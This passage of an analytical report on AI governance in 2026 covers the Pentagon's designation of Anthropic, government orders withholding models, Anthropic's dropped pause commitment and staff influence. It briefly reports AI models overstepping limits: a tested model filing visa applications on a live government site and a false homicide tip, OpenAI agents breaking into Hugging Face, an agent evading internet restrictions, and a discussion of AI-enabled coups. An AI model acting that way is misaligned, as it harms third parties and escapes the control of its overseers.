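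On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

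Henderson's reading seems more natural for a law aimed at sabotage and spying, because a supplier that openly refuses a job gives its customer time to find another supplier. The majority's reading is also somewhat persuasive, because a general who needs a system to work during a battle may not care why it refuses.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The 2018 law could still lead to a wider ban after a review by several agencies, as Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) explains. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create risks for everyone who relies on Claude in federal work.

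On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November, the court had not decided on the request.

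Anthropic lost the contract but kept its two restrictions, so the Pentagon did not gain control of the company's safeguards. Officials still wanted its technology and continued to negotiate after the designation. By August the government was discussing how it might use the company's Mythos model.

The effect on other developers may be larger. In January Hegseth had ordered an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, and he told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. Anthropic now argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If that is right, some companies will give in without a dispute for a court to review.

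### Orders to hold back models

The most direct state control in 2026 has the least clear legal basis. Around mid-year, the administration ordered Anthropic to block all access to its Mythos and Fable models, then later allowed it to restore access. At the administration's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for government-approved partners. Engadget reported both events but did not name a law behind either.

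The administration gave up no authority when it lifted the block. If Anthropic had refused the order, a court might have had to decide whether the government had the authority to issue it. Because Anthropic complied, that question remains unsettled, and the next official who wants a model withdrawn can cite Anthropic's compliance. Higgs's thesis would predict this kind of lasting effect, but the evidence is thin. The order may have rested on a security law that officials never made public, or it may have been an informal demand that Anthropic judged too risky to defy.

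### Voluntary review and who can revoke it

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on reviewing powerful models, after postponing a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text. The order sets up a process with three steps:

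1. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be earlier than the public release, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order also states that nothing in its section on model review authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. It therefore gave officials no power to block Mythos and Fable, but it did not stop them from using another law.

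A voluntary review can still become hard to avoid. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the law firm Taft says it expects that taking part may become an industry norm. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the framework could be a foundation for stronger federal oversight. A developer that skipped the review would also have to explain why if its model later helped someone attack a hospital.

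Executive orders are easy to cancel. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their most powerful models. Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, marks its entry for the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, as defunct. This is good evidence that state control does not only increase. Yet within 18 months Trump had created his own arrangement for the government to examine new models. Presidents of both parties apparently want to know what these models can do, even when they disagree about whether to require companies to tell them.

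### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the term Trump wants agencies to use for AI. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to supervise the whole system.

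Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord sets no common testing method and provides for no government-appointed auditor, so a company can apparently choose an auditor it finds easy to work with.

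The Accord might still gain some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. The FTC could try the same argument against a developer that publicly promised an outside audit and never held one, though nobody has tested this in court.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of four officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and including the FTC's chairman. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the Force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play in overseeing AI, and will also consider how to use existing government powers.

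The Force made its first major demand within days. Anthropic had disclosed that a model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website, and that another incident involved a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The Force responded that developers must report such incidents and repair any harm, and warned, "This notification and remediation process is not optional." *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) contrasts this statement with the voluntary system Trump had just approved.

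Federal officials had not shown that the duty was legally binding. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the statement set out no penalties. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that on 17 October Clayton cited the visa incident as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. The Force would have little need to consider this if reporting were already a legal duty. Federal agencies had also just published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

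Developers may comply anyway. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that Emil Michael is designing the reporting process. Michael negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the memo that justified the company's designation. A developer that receives a request from him knows that the last disagreement ended in that designation. Complying would also add little work, because California already requires large developers to report serious incidents.

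### A public stake in OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that the US government take 5% of OpenAI and similar stakes in Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The money could go into a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. Engadget reports that any deal would need approval from Congress. VandeHei and Allen still described the plan as preliminary on 20 October.

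A 5% stake would bring the government money but hardly any control. The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, and Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general votes. A passive stake could even strengthen the people in charge. When the government bought its Intel shares in 2025, it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. If a holder of 5% always votes with the board, opponents need about 52.6% of the remaining votes to win a majority.

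China's "golden shares", by contrast, give the Communist Party special votes and vetoes over company decisions, according to *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, a Hindustan Times opinion piece against the OpenAI plan. The rights attached to such a share can matter far more than its size. In 2021, for example, a state-backed fund bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in China and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.

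The United States has used this device too. The Trump administration demanded a veto over some of U.S. Steel's decisions before it let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company, and it used that veto to stop an Illinois plant from closing. An ordinary 5% stake carries no such right, but a government could ask for a veto later, especially if the company needed its help with permits or loans.

### Arguments over public ownership

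The main argument for government ownership is that the public should share in the profits of a technology that it helps to pay for and that may put many people out of work. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own a half stake in the large AI companies. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues for small non-voting stakes in return for public computing power, contracts or energy support. He thinks such stakes could also make people trust the companies more.

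In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright government ownership, and "soft" nationalisation through stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, whereas officials who co-own AI systems would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

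Altman's plan partly avoids this objection, because a government with equal stakes in five rivals has less reason to favour one of them, though it would still have a reason to favour those five over a newcomer. Thierer's point about taxes is stronger, since a tax can raise money without making the government a shareholder. But a tax on profits collects little from a company that is still losing money, whereas a shareholder gains as soon as the company's value rises.

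Kalash also worries about conflicts of interest. If a public fund owned 5% of a developer worth $1tn, a safety rule that cut the developer's value by a tenth would cost the fund $5bn, so ministers might hesitate to impose it. He proposes that an independent fund hold the shares, with little or no voting power, and that the company get no protection from lawsuits, competition law or bankruptcy. These limits are sensible, but a future government could remove them when it most wanted influence.

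### Does nationalisation happen by degrees?

According to Futurism, Altman said in March 2026 that he had long thought it might be better if a government project built AGI, though he considered this unlikely on the current path. Kalash thinks governments will rarely seize companies outright. He argues that nationalisation starts with stakes, subsidies, procurement, export controls and security vetoes, and that by this definition it has already begun. One of his examples is India, where the government may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI after supporting it with public computing power.

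His definition is a useful warning, but it is too broad to serve as a description. A subsidy may give officials no say over what a company does, while an order to withdraw a model gives them a lot. In 2026 the US government temporarily controlled the release of some models, but it did not choose what any developer trained, failed to make Anthropic drop its two restrictions, and could not remove any director.

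Small steps toward state control need not lead to larger ones. The US Treasury, which had never wanted to run a car company, took about 61% of General Motors when it rescued the carmaker in 2009. It sold its last shares in 2013, having lost roughly $10bn on the rescue. But a government whose armed forces relied on a developer's models, or whose voters received a yearly dividend from the developer's shares, would find it much harder to withdraw.

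## Change agents and gradual change

People can change an AI developer's rules without winning a dispute over its charter, a bill or an executive order. In February 2026, Anthropic's board withdrew the company's best-known safety promise, which was to pause whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. That year, staff, executives, outside evaluators and campaigners also tried to change what developers do. They altered many decisions but moved very little authority between bodies.

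### Four ways to change a rule

Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010) sets out to explain how institutions change between critical junctures. They start from the fact that no rule is precise enough to cover every situation, and that the people who apply a rule are often not the people who wrote it. Opponents can therefore keep fighting over what a rule means and how strictly to enforce it long after they have stopped contesting its text.

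They distinguish four types of change. The examples in the table concern an imagined company with a rule that an outside panel must test each model before the public can use it.

| Type | What happens to the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | A new rule replaces it | The company abolishes the panel and lets the chief executive decide |
| Layering | It stays, and new rules appear beside it | The company adds a faster route for "minor updates" that skips the panel |
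| Drift | It stays, but circumstances change and nobody adapts it | The company keeps its most powerful models for internal use, which the rule doesn't cover |
| Conversion | It stays, but people put it to a new use | The company uses the panel's approval mainly as a defence in lawsuits |

Drift is easy to miss because it requires no action. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of Japan, where the Liberal Democratic Party neglected to move parliamentary seats to the growing cities. The electoral rules stayed the same while rural votes came to count for more. Their example of layering is European pensions, where social democrats stopped conservatives from dismantling public schemes but couldn't stop them from adding voluntary private ones.

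### Who succeeds, and where

The likely type of change depends on whether defenders of a rule can block changes to it and on how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing it.

| Defenders' vetoes | Discretion | Likely change | Agents who tend to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Narrow | Layering | Subversives |
| Strong | Wide | Drift | Parasites |
| Weak | Narrow | Displacement | Insurrectionaries |
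| Weak | Wide | Conversion | Opportunists |

Strong vetoes make displacement and conversion difficult, because defenders can block changes to a rule's text and to how people apply it. But a veto doesn't help them update the rule as the world changes, and it may not stop others from adding new rules alongside the existing one.

Insurrectionaries attack a rule openly. Subversives want to replace it too, but obey it in the meantime and build an alternative at its edges, as Brazilian health activists did when they developed local services under the military dictatorship. Parasites exploit a rule they depend on. In Kenya, fraudsters sold fake land documents, which worked only as long as buyers trusted real ones. Opportunists have no strong view of the rule and use it however suits them. In the early 1980s, France passed laws meant to strengthen trade unions, and employers used them to set up company-level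 bodies that competed with the unions.

The labels describe roles, so the same person can be an insurrectionary in one dispute and an opportunist in another.

The theory is better at describing change than at predicting it. The US Constitution is extremely hard to amend, yet lawyers and judges have repeatedly converted its one-line commerce clause, using it to support labour rights in the 1930s and civil rights in the 1960s. The table would lead us to expect drift instead. Mahoney and Thelen could rightly reply that a veto over the text isn't a veto over its interpretation, but then predicting change requires knowing who could block each separate step, which is often clear only afterwards.

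### The pause commitment of 2023

Anthropic (2023) modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each "AI Safety Level" set out the safeguards needed for models with a given degree of danger. Under the policy, if Anthropic's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, the company would pause training or delay release until the safeguards were adequate.

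The policy left Anthropic fairly little discretion over when to test. The company would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also accounts for better training methods. The tests were meant to raise an alarm at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If the danger began at 60 units, for example, the tests would raise an alarm from 10 units onwards. If a model raised no alarm at 9 units, Anthropic would test it again at 36 and find the problem before reaching 60. The main loophole was that the company could decide an alarm had been too cautious, write new tests and carry on.

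Later versions widened this discretion, as the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records. In October 2024 the company replaced the sixfold margin with more general requirements, and allowed itself to argue that a model was far from dangerous instead of relying on tests fixed in advance. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its level 3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that those safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

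Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It said, for instance, that testing every three months had pushed its teams towards frequent tests instead of thorough ones. That is plausible, but the changes also gave the company more say over whether it was complying.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) removed the general commitment to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call this version the most significant update so far.

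| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic promises to pause or delay | Whenever its safeguards fall behind its models | When it has a clear lead, or when all its close competitors have strong safeguards |
| What it says about reckless competitors | It might loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments | It makes no promise to delay if they press on without strong safeguards |
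| Money | It will plan its finances so that it can afford a pause | The governance commitments include no such promise |
| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board, in consultation with the trust, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |

The new promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic initially defined as those that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. The first promise also applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. That evidence will probably be rare, because the median lead on Epoch AI's index has lasted about seven weeks.

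### Displacement by the front door

Anthropic's board had the power to change the policy in 2023 and still had it in 2026. The trust had a right to be consulted but no veto, and staff, customers and the public had no formal role. By Levinson and Sachs's measure, the pause commitment was hardly entrenched, because removing it required the same procedure as amending any other part of the policy.

The theory predicts conversion when vetoes are weak and discretion is wide. Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause and defined the higher safety levels so generously that it would never have to pause. It acknowledged this option when it announced the new version, but rejected it because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It chose displacement instead and said so publicly.

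Anthropic at least displaced the promise openly, so critics could see what had gone and object on the same day. That would have been much harder if the promise had survived on paper but lost its force. Much of the old structure remained, including the responsible officer and the channels for staff to report violations. Anthropic also added a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

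The company made four more revisions by July. In April it added that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its formal promises did not cover, which restored some of the old language without restoring the obligation.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic's main argument was about collective action. It said that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. The company admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

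Anthropic also said that the policy had failed in ways it had not foreseen. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer easily argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. By the time a laboratory trial had finished, more powerful models were available. The company added that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might not be able to build some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model. It also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

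Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if its competitors made none. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for people's impression that the policy was a binding promise.

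One reader commented under the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the impression that the policy was binding was deliberate, because Anthropic employees had told him so more than a dozen times. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

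Karnofsky is right that the policy allowed revision from the start. But the 2023 emergency clause described a situation much more extreme than ordinary competition, in which a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe. Someone who read that clause and heard employees describe the policy as binding had good reason to expect that competition from commercial rivals would not end it. Mahoney and Thelen stress that rules depend on shared understandings as well as on their wording. Anthropic followed the policy's wording but broke an understanding that its own staff had encouraged.

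The old policy had effects that outlasted it. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and California, New York and the EU later required or encouraged published safety frameworks. The practice of publishing a policy continued after Anthropic, the first developer to adopt it, removed the most demanding part of its own.

Whether public goals can replace binding promises is still unclear. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company met one goal almost three months early by building an automated system to find weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. This is an achievement, but Anthropic set the goal, chose the test and judged the result. It can also meet this kind of goal without limiting how fast it trains models.

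### What staff have changed

The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026. Two months later Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so he may at least have taken the phrase from the letter. It is harder to show that the letter changed any company's behaviour, because in the same month OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. That gave executives a separate and more urgent reason to slow down.

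Resignations are also hard to assess. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he gave up unvested equity by leaving, which makes his warning more credible. But when researchers resign in protest, fewer people who are inclined to object remain at the company.

Former OpenAI staff won a clearer victory in 2024. The news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Within about a week, the company said it would release them from those promises. Anthropic now commits in its policy not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. These changes didn't give staff any authority over models, but they reduced the risk of speaking out.

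Staff can also influence developers by choosing where to work. In thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies then became much more interested in the same practices. thezvi suspects that some recruits name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Rivals would then be responding to a preference that hardly exists, though they might still adopt the practice if they believed the recruits.

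The OpenAI revolt of 2023 is the only clear case in which staff changed who held authority. They did it to restore a chief executive whose dismissal seems to have been partly about safety, so staff power does not always favor caution.

Staff also need access to information, because they cannot object to a risk they don't know about. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to share its complete risk reports with all staff who had ordinary security clearance. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* reduced this to at least 200 employees, with lightly edited reports for the rest. The company said that, as it grew, some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. Two hundred people are still enough to make a cover-up difficult, though the policy doesn't say how Anthropic should choose them.

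### Pauses by executives

Executives changed the largest decisions of 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks in August and delayed its biggest planned training run until the 28th. OpenAI stopped more training in September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions. According to Reuters, it also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

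Anthropic followed on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of early training for its next model from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the dangers of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. He said the delay was a precaution, not a response to an incident. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*, the company had already moved dozens of employees to safety work and planned to move more than 100 others.

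Anthropic apparently decided on the six-week delay without either of its formal conditions for delay being met. This counts against the view that the February policy showed Anthropic would never slow down alone. thezvi had reached the same conclusion from the company's prospectus weeks earlier. However, six weeks is short, and OpenAI had already paused.

The pause of November 2026 is also a good example of a reversible decision. Anthropic will review its progress in January and extend the delay if it isn't satisfied, by a standard it sets itself. The pause happened because the chief executive wanted it, whereas the 2023 policy would have required one under stated conditions even if the chief executive disliked it. Critics who doubt that future leaders will be as cautious have reason to prefer the 2023 policy, even though Anthropic abandoned it before it forced a pause.

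EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI research. If the framework includes conditions that outsiders can check, it could restore part of what version 3.0 removed.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators gained more formal standing in 2026, though mostly as observers. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Embedded evaluators may hear about a problem weeks before anyone else, but they still need someone with authority to act on it.

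Anthropic's own policy shows how changes in detail can transfer authority. In February the policy let the company's executives choose the reviewers of its risk reports after consulting the board and the trust. Since April the trustees have had to approve the choice, so they can reject a reviewer who is friendly to the executives. They can also demand a review that the executives did not want.

The reviewers cannot stop a model. They read the report with very few redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may have no financial interest in the company, and should not depend entirely on it and similar companies for their income. These conditions are sensible, but a reviewer who wants to be invited back still has a reason to soften criticism.

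In his November essay, Amodei called for laws requiring testing by government agencies or independent organisations. Such laws would matter more than voluntary invitations to test, which a company can withdraw.

### Investors, litigants and campaign committees

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence against the common view that investors punish caution, since the price may have moved for other reasons and investors might react very differently to a delay of a year. But it does count against the stronger claim that any pause at a listed company will cause a panic. Investors have had more effect at OpenAI, which removed the limits on their returns.

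Lawsuits have more often made developers pay money than give up control. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and to destroy the files, but it remained free to decide what to train next. Musk's suit against OpenAI failed, while the attorneys general, whose consent OpenAI needed, won lasting conditions without a trial. A litigant who wins damages has to bring a new case over the next dispute, but an official who can refuse consent may only have to wait until the developer needs it.

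Both sides of the argument over regulation now have campaign committees. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100m in pledges from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20m to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Neither side had obtained a federal law by the end of November 2026. Leading the Future first targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier safety bill, but the governor signed a weakened version of that bill a month later. These committees may have more effect by discouraging legislators from introducing bills. Callander's account of political power would suggest that a legislator who sees a colleague face millions of dollars in hostile advertising may quietly drop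 a proposal, and researchers who count only failed votes would miss this.

### When AI does the staff's work

Employees can pressure a developer because they are hard to replace. If AI systems take over more of the research, threats to resign should become less effective.

Suppose a company's researchers all do equal amounts of work, and 60% of them threaten to leave. If AI does none of the research, the company would lose 60% of its output if they left. If AI does 26% of the research unaided, the company would lose 44%. If AI does 90%, the company would lose only 6%, and its leaders could probably let those researchers leave.

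In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, so much of it might stop if the supervisors left. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a higher figure for code, with Claude writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software in May 2026. This figure is even weaker evidence about bargaining power, because the people who decide what the code should do and check whether it works may be harder to replace than the people who used to type it. Automation could even make a few of them more powerful for a while. If 20 people know how to supervise the systems that do most of the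 research, they could stop that research by walking out together.

The trend in how much leaders depend on other people matters more than how much they depend on them now. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders who wanted to seize power illegitimately have always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers and officials had to carry out orders, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. A leader with AI systems that can do the same work no longer needs those people, and if the systems also obey that leader above everyone else, nobody can refuse. The argument applies to the head of an AI company as well as to the head of a government, and the company has the advantage of using the most capable systems first.

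A developer could also train its AI models to reject illegal orders from anyone, including its own chief executive, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to do something like this. But a model's refusal is only as reliable as the process that trained it. If the chief executive can have the model retrained over a weekend, the model provides much less protection than 700 employees with other job offers.

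Anthropic appears to take this danger seriously. Its February policy recommends that developers of very advanced AI restrict what employees can do with internal models, "up to and including the company's CEO". This is one of its industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. Anthropic itself plans to keep a central record of all important development work and use AI to search it for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The record could expose a chief executive who misused the company's models, but it could also help that chief executive identify dissenters, depending on who can read it.

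Anthropic has also revised its definition of automated research, which changes when some of these stronger precautions begin. Under the July version, the company would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools did a great deal to speed up research but the overall rate of progress stayed constant. This may be a reasonable test for runaway progress, but it is a poor test of staff power because a company could replace most of its researchers without progressing any faster.

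Employees who want a lasting say therefore have a reason to seek formal rights while their employers still need them. One model is German law, which lets staff elect half of the supervisory board in companies with more than 2,000 employees, however easy those staff would be to replace. But the share falls to a third in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and generally disappears below that. So a company that automated enough jobs could drop its employee directors without any change in the law, which Mahoney and Thelen would call drift.

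## Does the turnover of chips and models reopen control?

AI developers withdraw most models within two years and most chips within a decade. This suggests an optimistic argument about entrenchment, which has three premises:

1. Control rests on assets that soon need replacing.
2. Each replacement is an occasion to decide again who is in charge.
3. Somebody other than the people already in charge can use that occasion.

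The argument that turnover reopens control works better for a company's lead over its rivals than for the authority to run the company. New generations of technology can ruin companies and make laws out of date, but no new chip or model is publicly known to have changed who controls a frontier developer.

### How long chips last

AI chips last longer than many people assume. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* reports that Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, says the company's seven- and eight-year-old chips are still in full use. The article also repeats a common claim, from an unnamed AI architect at Google, that heavily used chips last only one to three years.

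*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) collects better evidence on GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. An American supercomputing centre replaced only 0.36% of its A100 chips a year and 0.82% of its newer H100s, though the H100 figure rests on two replacements. The 9% annual failure rate often quoted from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model is based on interruptions to the work, including memory faults, most of which a restart fixes. Google's cloud service retired its last P100 chips in September 2026 after nine years, and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight, though the chips still worked in both cases.

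A chip earns less as it ages. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and by 2026 the price was between $1.02 and $1.58. Running one costs about $0.40 an hour, so the owner still has good reason to keep it. A developer can likewise use its older chips to serve customers after it starts training its best models on newer chips.

### The dispute over depreciation

Investors disagree about how long chips stay valuable because the answer affects reported profits. A company spreads the cost of a machine over the years it expects to use it, which accountants call depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip. If the company expects to use it for four years, it reports a cost of $10,000 a year. If it expects to use it for eight, the annual cost falls to $5,000 and reported profits rise, even though the company paid the same amount for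 the chip.

The investor Michael Burry estimated in 2025 that the largest technology companies would understate their depreciation by about $176bn between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

Companies differ on how long servers last. In January 2025, Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five (Amazon, 2026), while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years (Meta, 2025). According to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*, longer estimates added $2.6bn to Meta's 2025 earnings.

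In September 2026 Nvidia showed investors a chart suggesting that its chips keep their value well beyond five years. Michael Burry objected that the chart used forecast rental income over an assumed eight-year life, not the prices people pay for used chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble*. He thinks old chips are expensive to rent only because memory and electricity are scarce.

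Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, takes the opposite view, saying that a cycle once thought to last four years probably lasts eight. Elon Musk claimed that H100s now rent for more than they did when new. That is hard to reconcile with Zeoli's figures, which show the price falling from above $8 an hour in mid-2023 to $2.75 in September 2026. Huang sells chips, Musk rents them out and Burry has bet against Nvidia, so all three have money at stake.

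Burry's view that chips lose their value quickly is bad news for the companies' investors, but it supports the optimistic argument about control, because companies would have to make new decisions more often. If Huang is right, the companies that own today's chips can rely on them for much longer.

### Models, buildings and charters

Models turn over much faster than chips. Anthropic released four versions of Claude Opus between May 2025 and February 2026, about one every three months. It stopped selling Claude 3 Opus to most customers after about 22 months, Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 16 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet after 12. The things around the chips and models last much longer.

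| What | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| A model on general sale | 12 to 22 months for these three Anthropic models |
| A server, in Amazon's accounts | 5 to 6 years |
| A GPU in a large cloud service | About 7 to 9 years |
| A power contract | 20 years for Microsoft's 2024 deal to reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island |
| A building, in Amazon's accounts | Up to 40 years |
| A charter or statute | Usually until somebody changes it |

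More of the money goes into the shorter-lived assets. At the end of 2025, Meta had $98.0bn of servers and network equipment, at cost, and $55.6bn of buildings. But the long-lived assets may be harder for rivals to get. In Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches ‘Financeable’ Chips*, Musk says that power, cooling and infrastructure limit the spread of AI more than chips do. Burry, who disagrees with Musk about almost everything else, also blames a shortage of power. If they are right, a company with a large grid connection has an advantage that will outlast several generations of chips.

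A new model also inherits a lot from earlier ones. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls early choices about training data and rules of behaviour "foundational imprints", and suggests that developers may pass them on to later systems. He does not measure this effect, but it is plausible, because a company that is happy with how its model behaves has little reason to start again.

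Control, in the sense of recognised authority, does not rest on chips or models, so replacing them does not reopen it. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta because his shares give him most of the votes. He would still have those votes if every chip Meta owns failed, though his control would be worth less.

### Has a new generation changed who decides?

The largest known changes in who controls a frontier developer had causes other than the turnover of chips and models. Three of OpenAI's directors lost their seats in a boardroom dispute in 2023, and two attorneys general gained a lasting say in the company's governance through charity law. SpaceX gained control of xAI by buying it. Anthropic's founders gained their special share when the company prepared to sell stock to the public.

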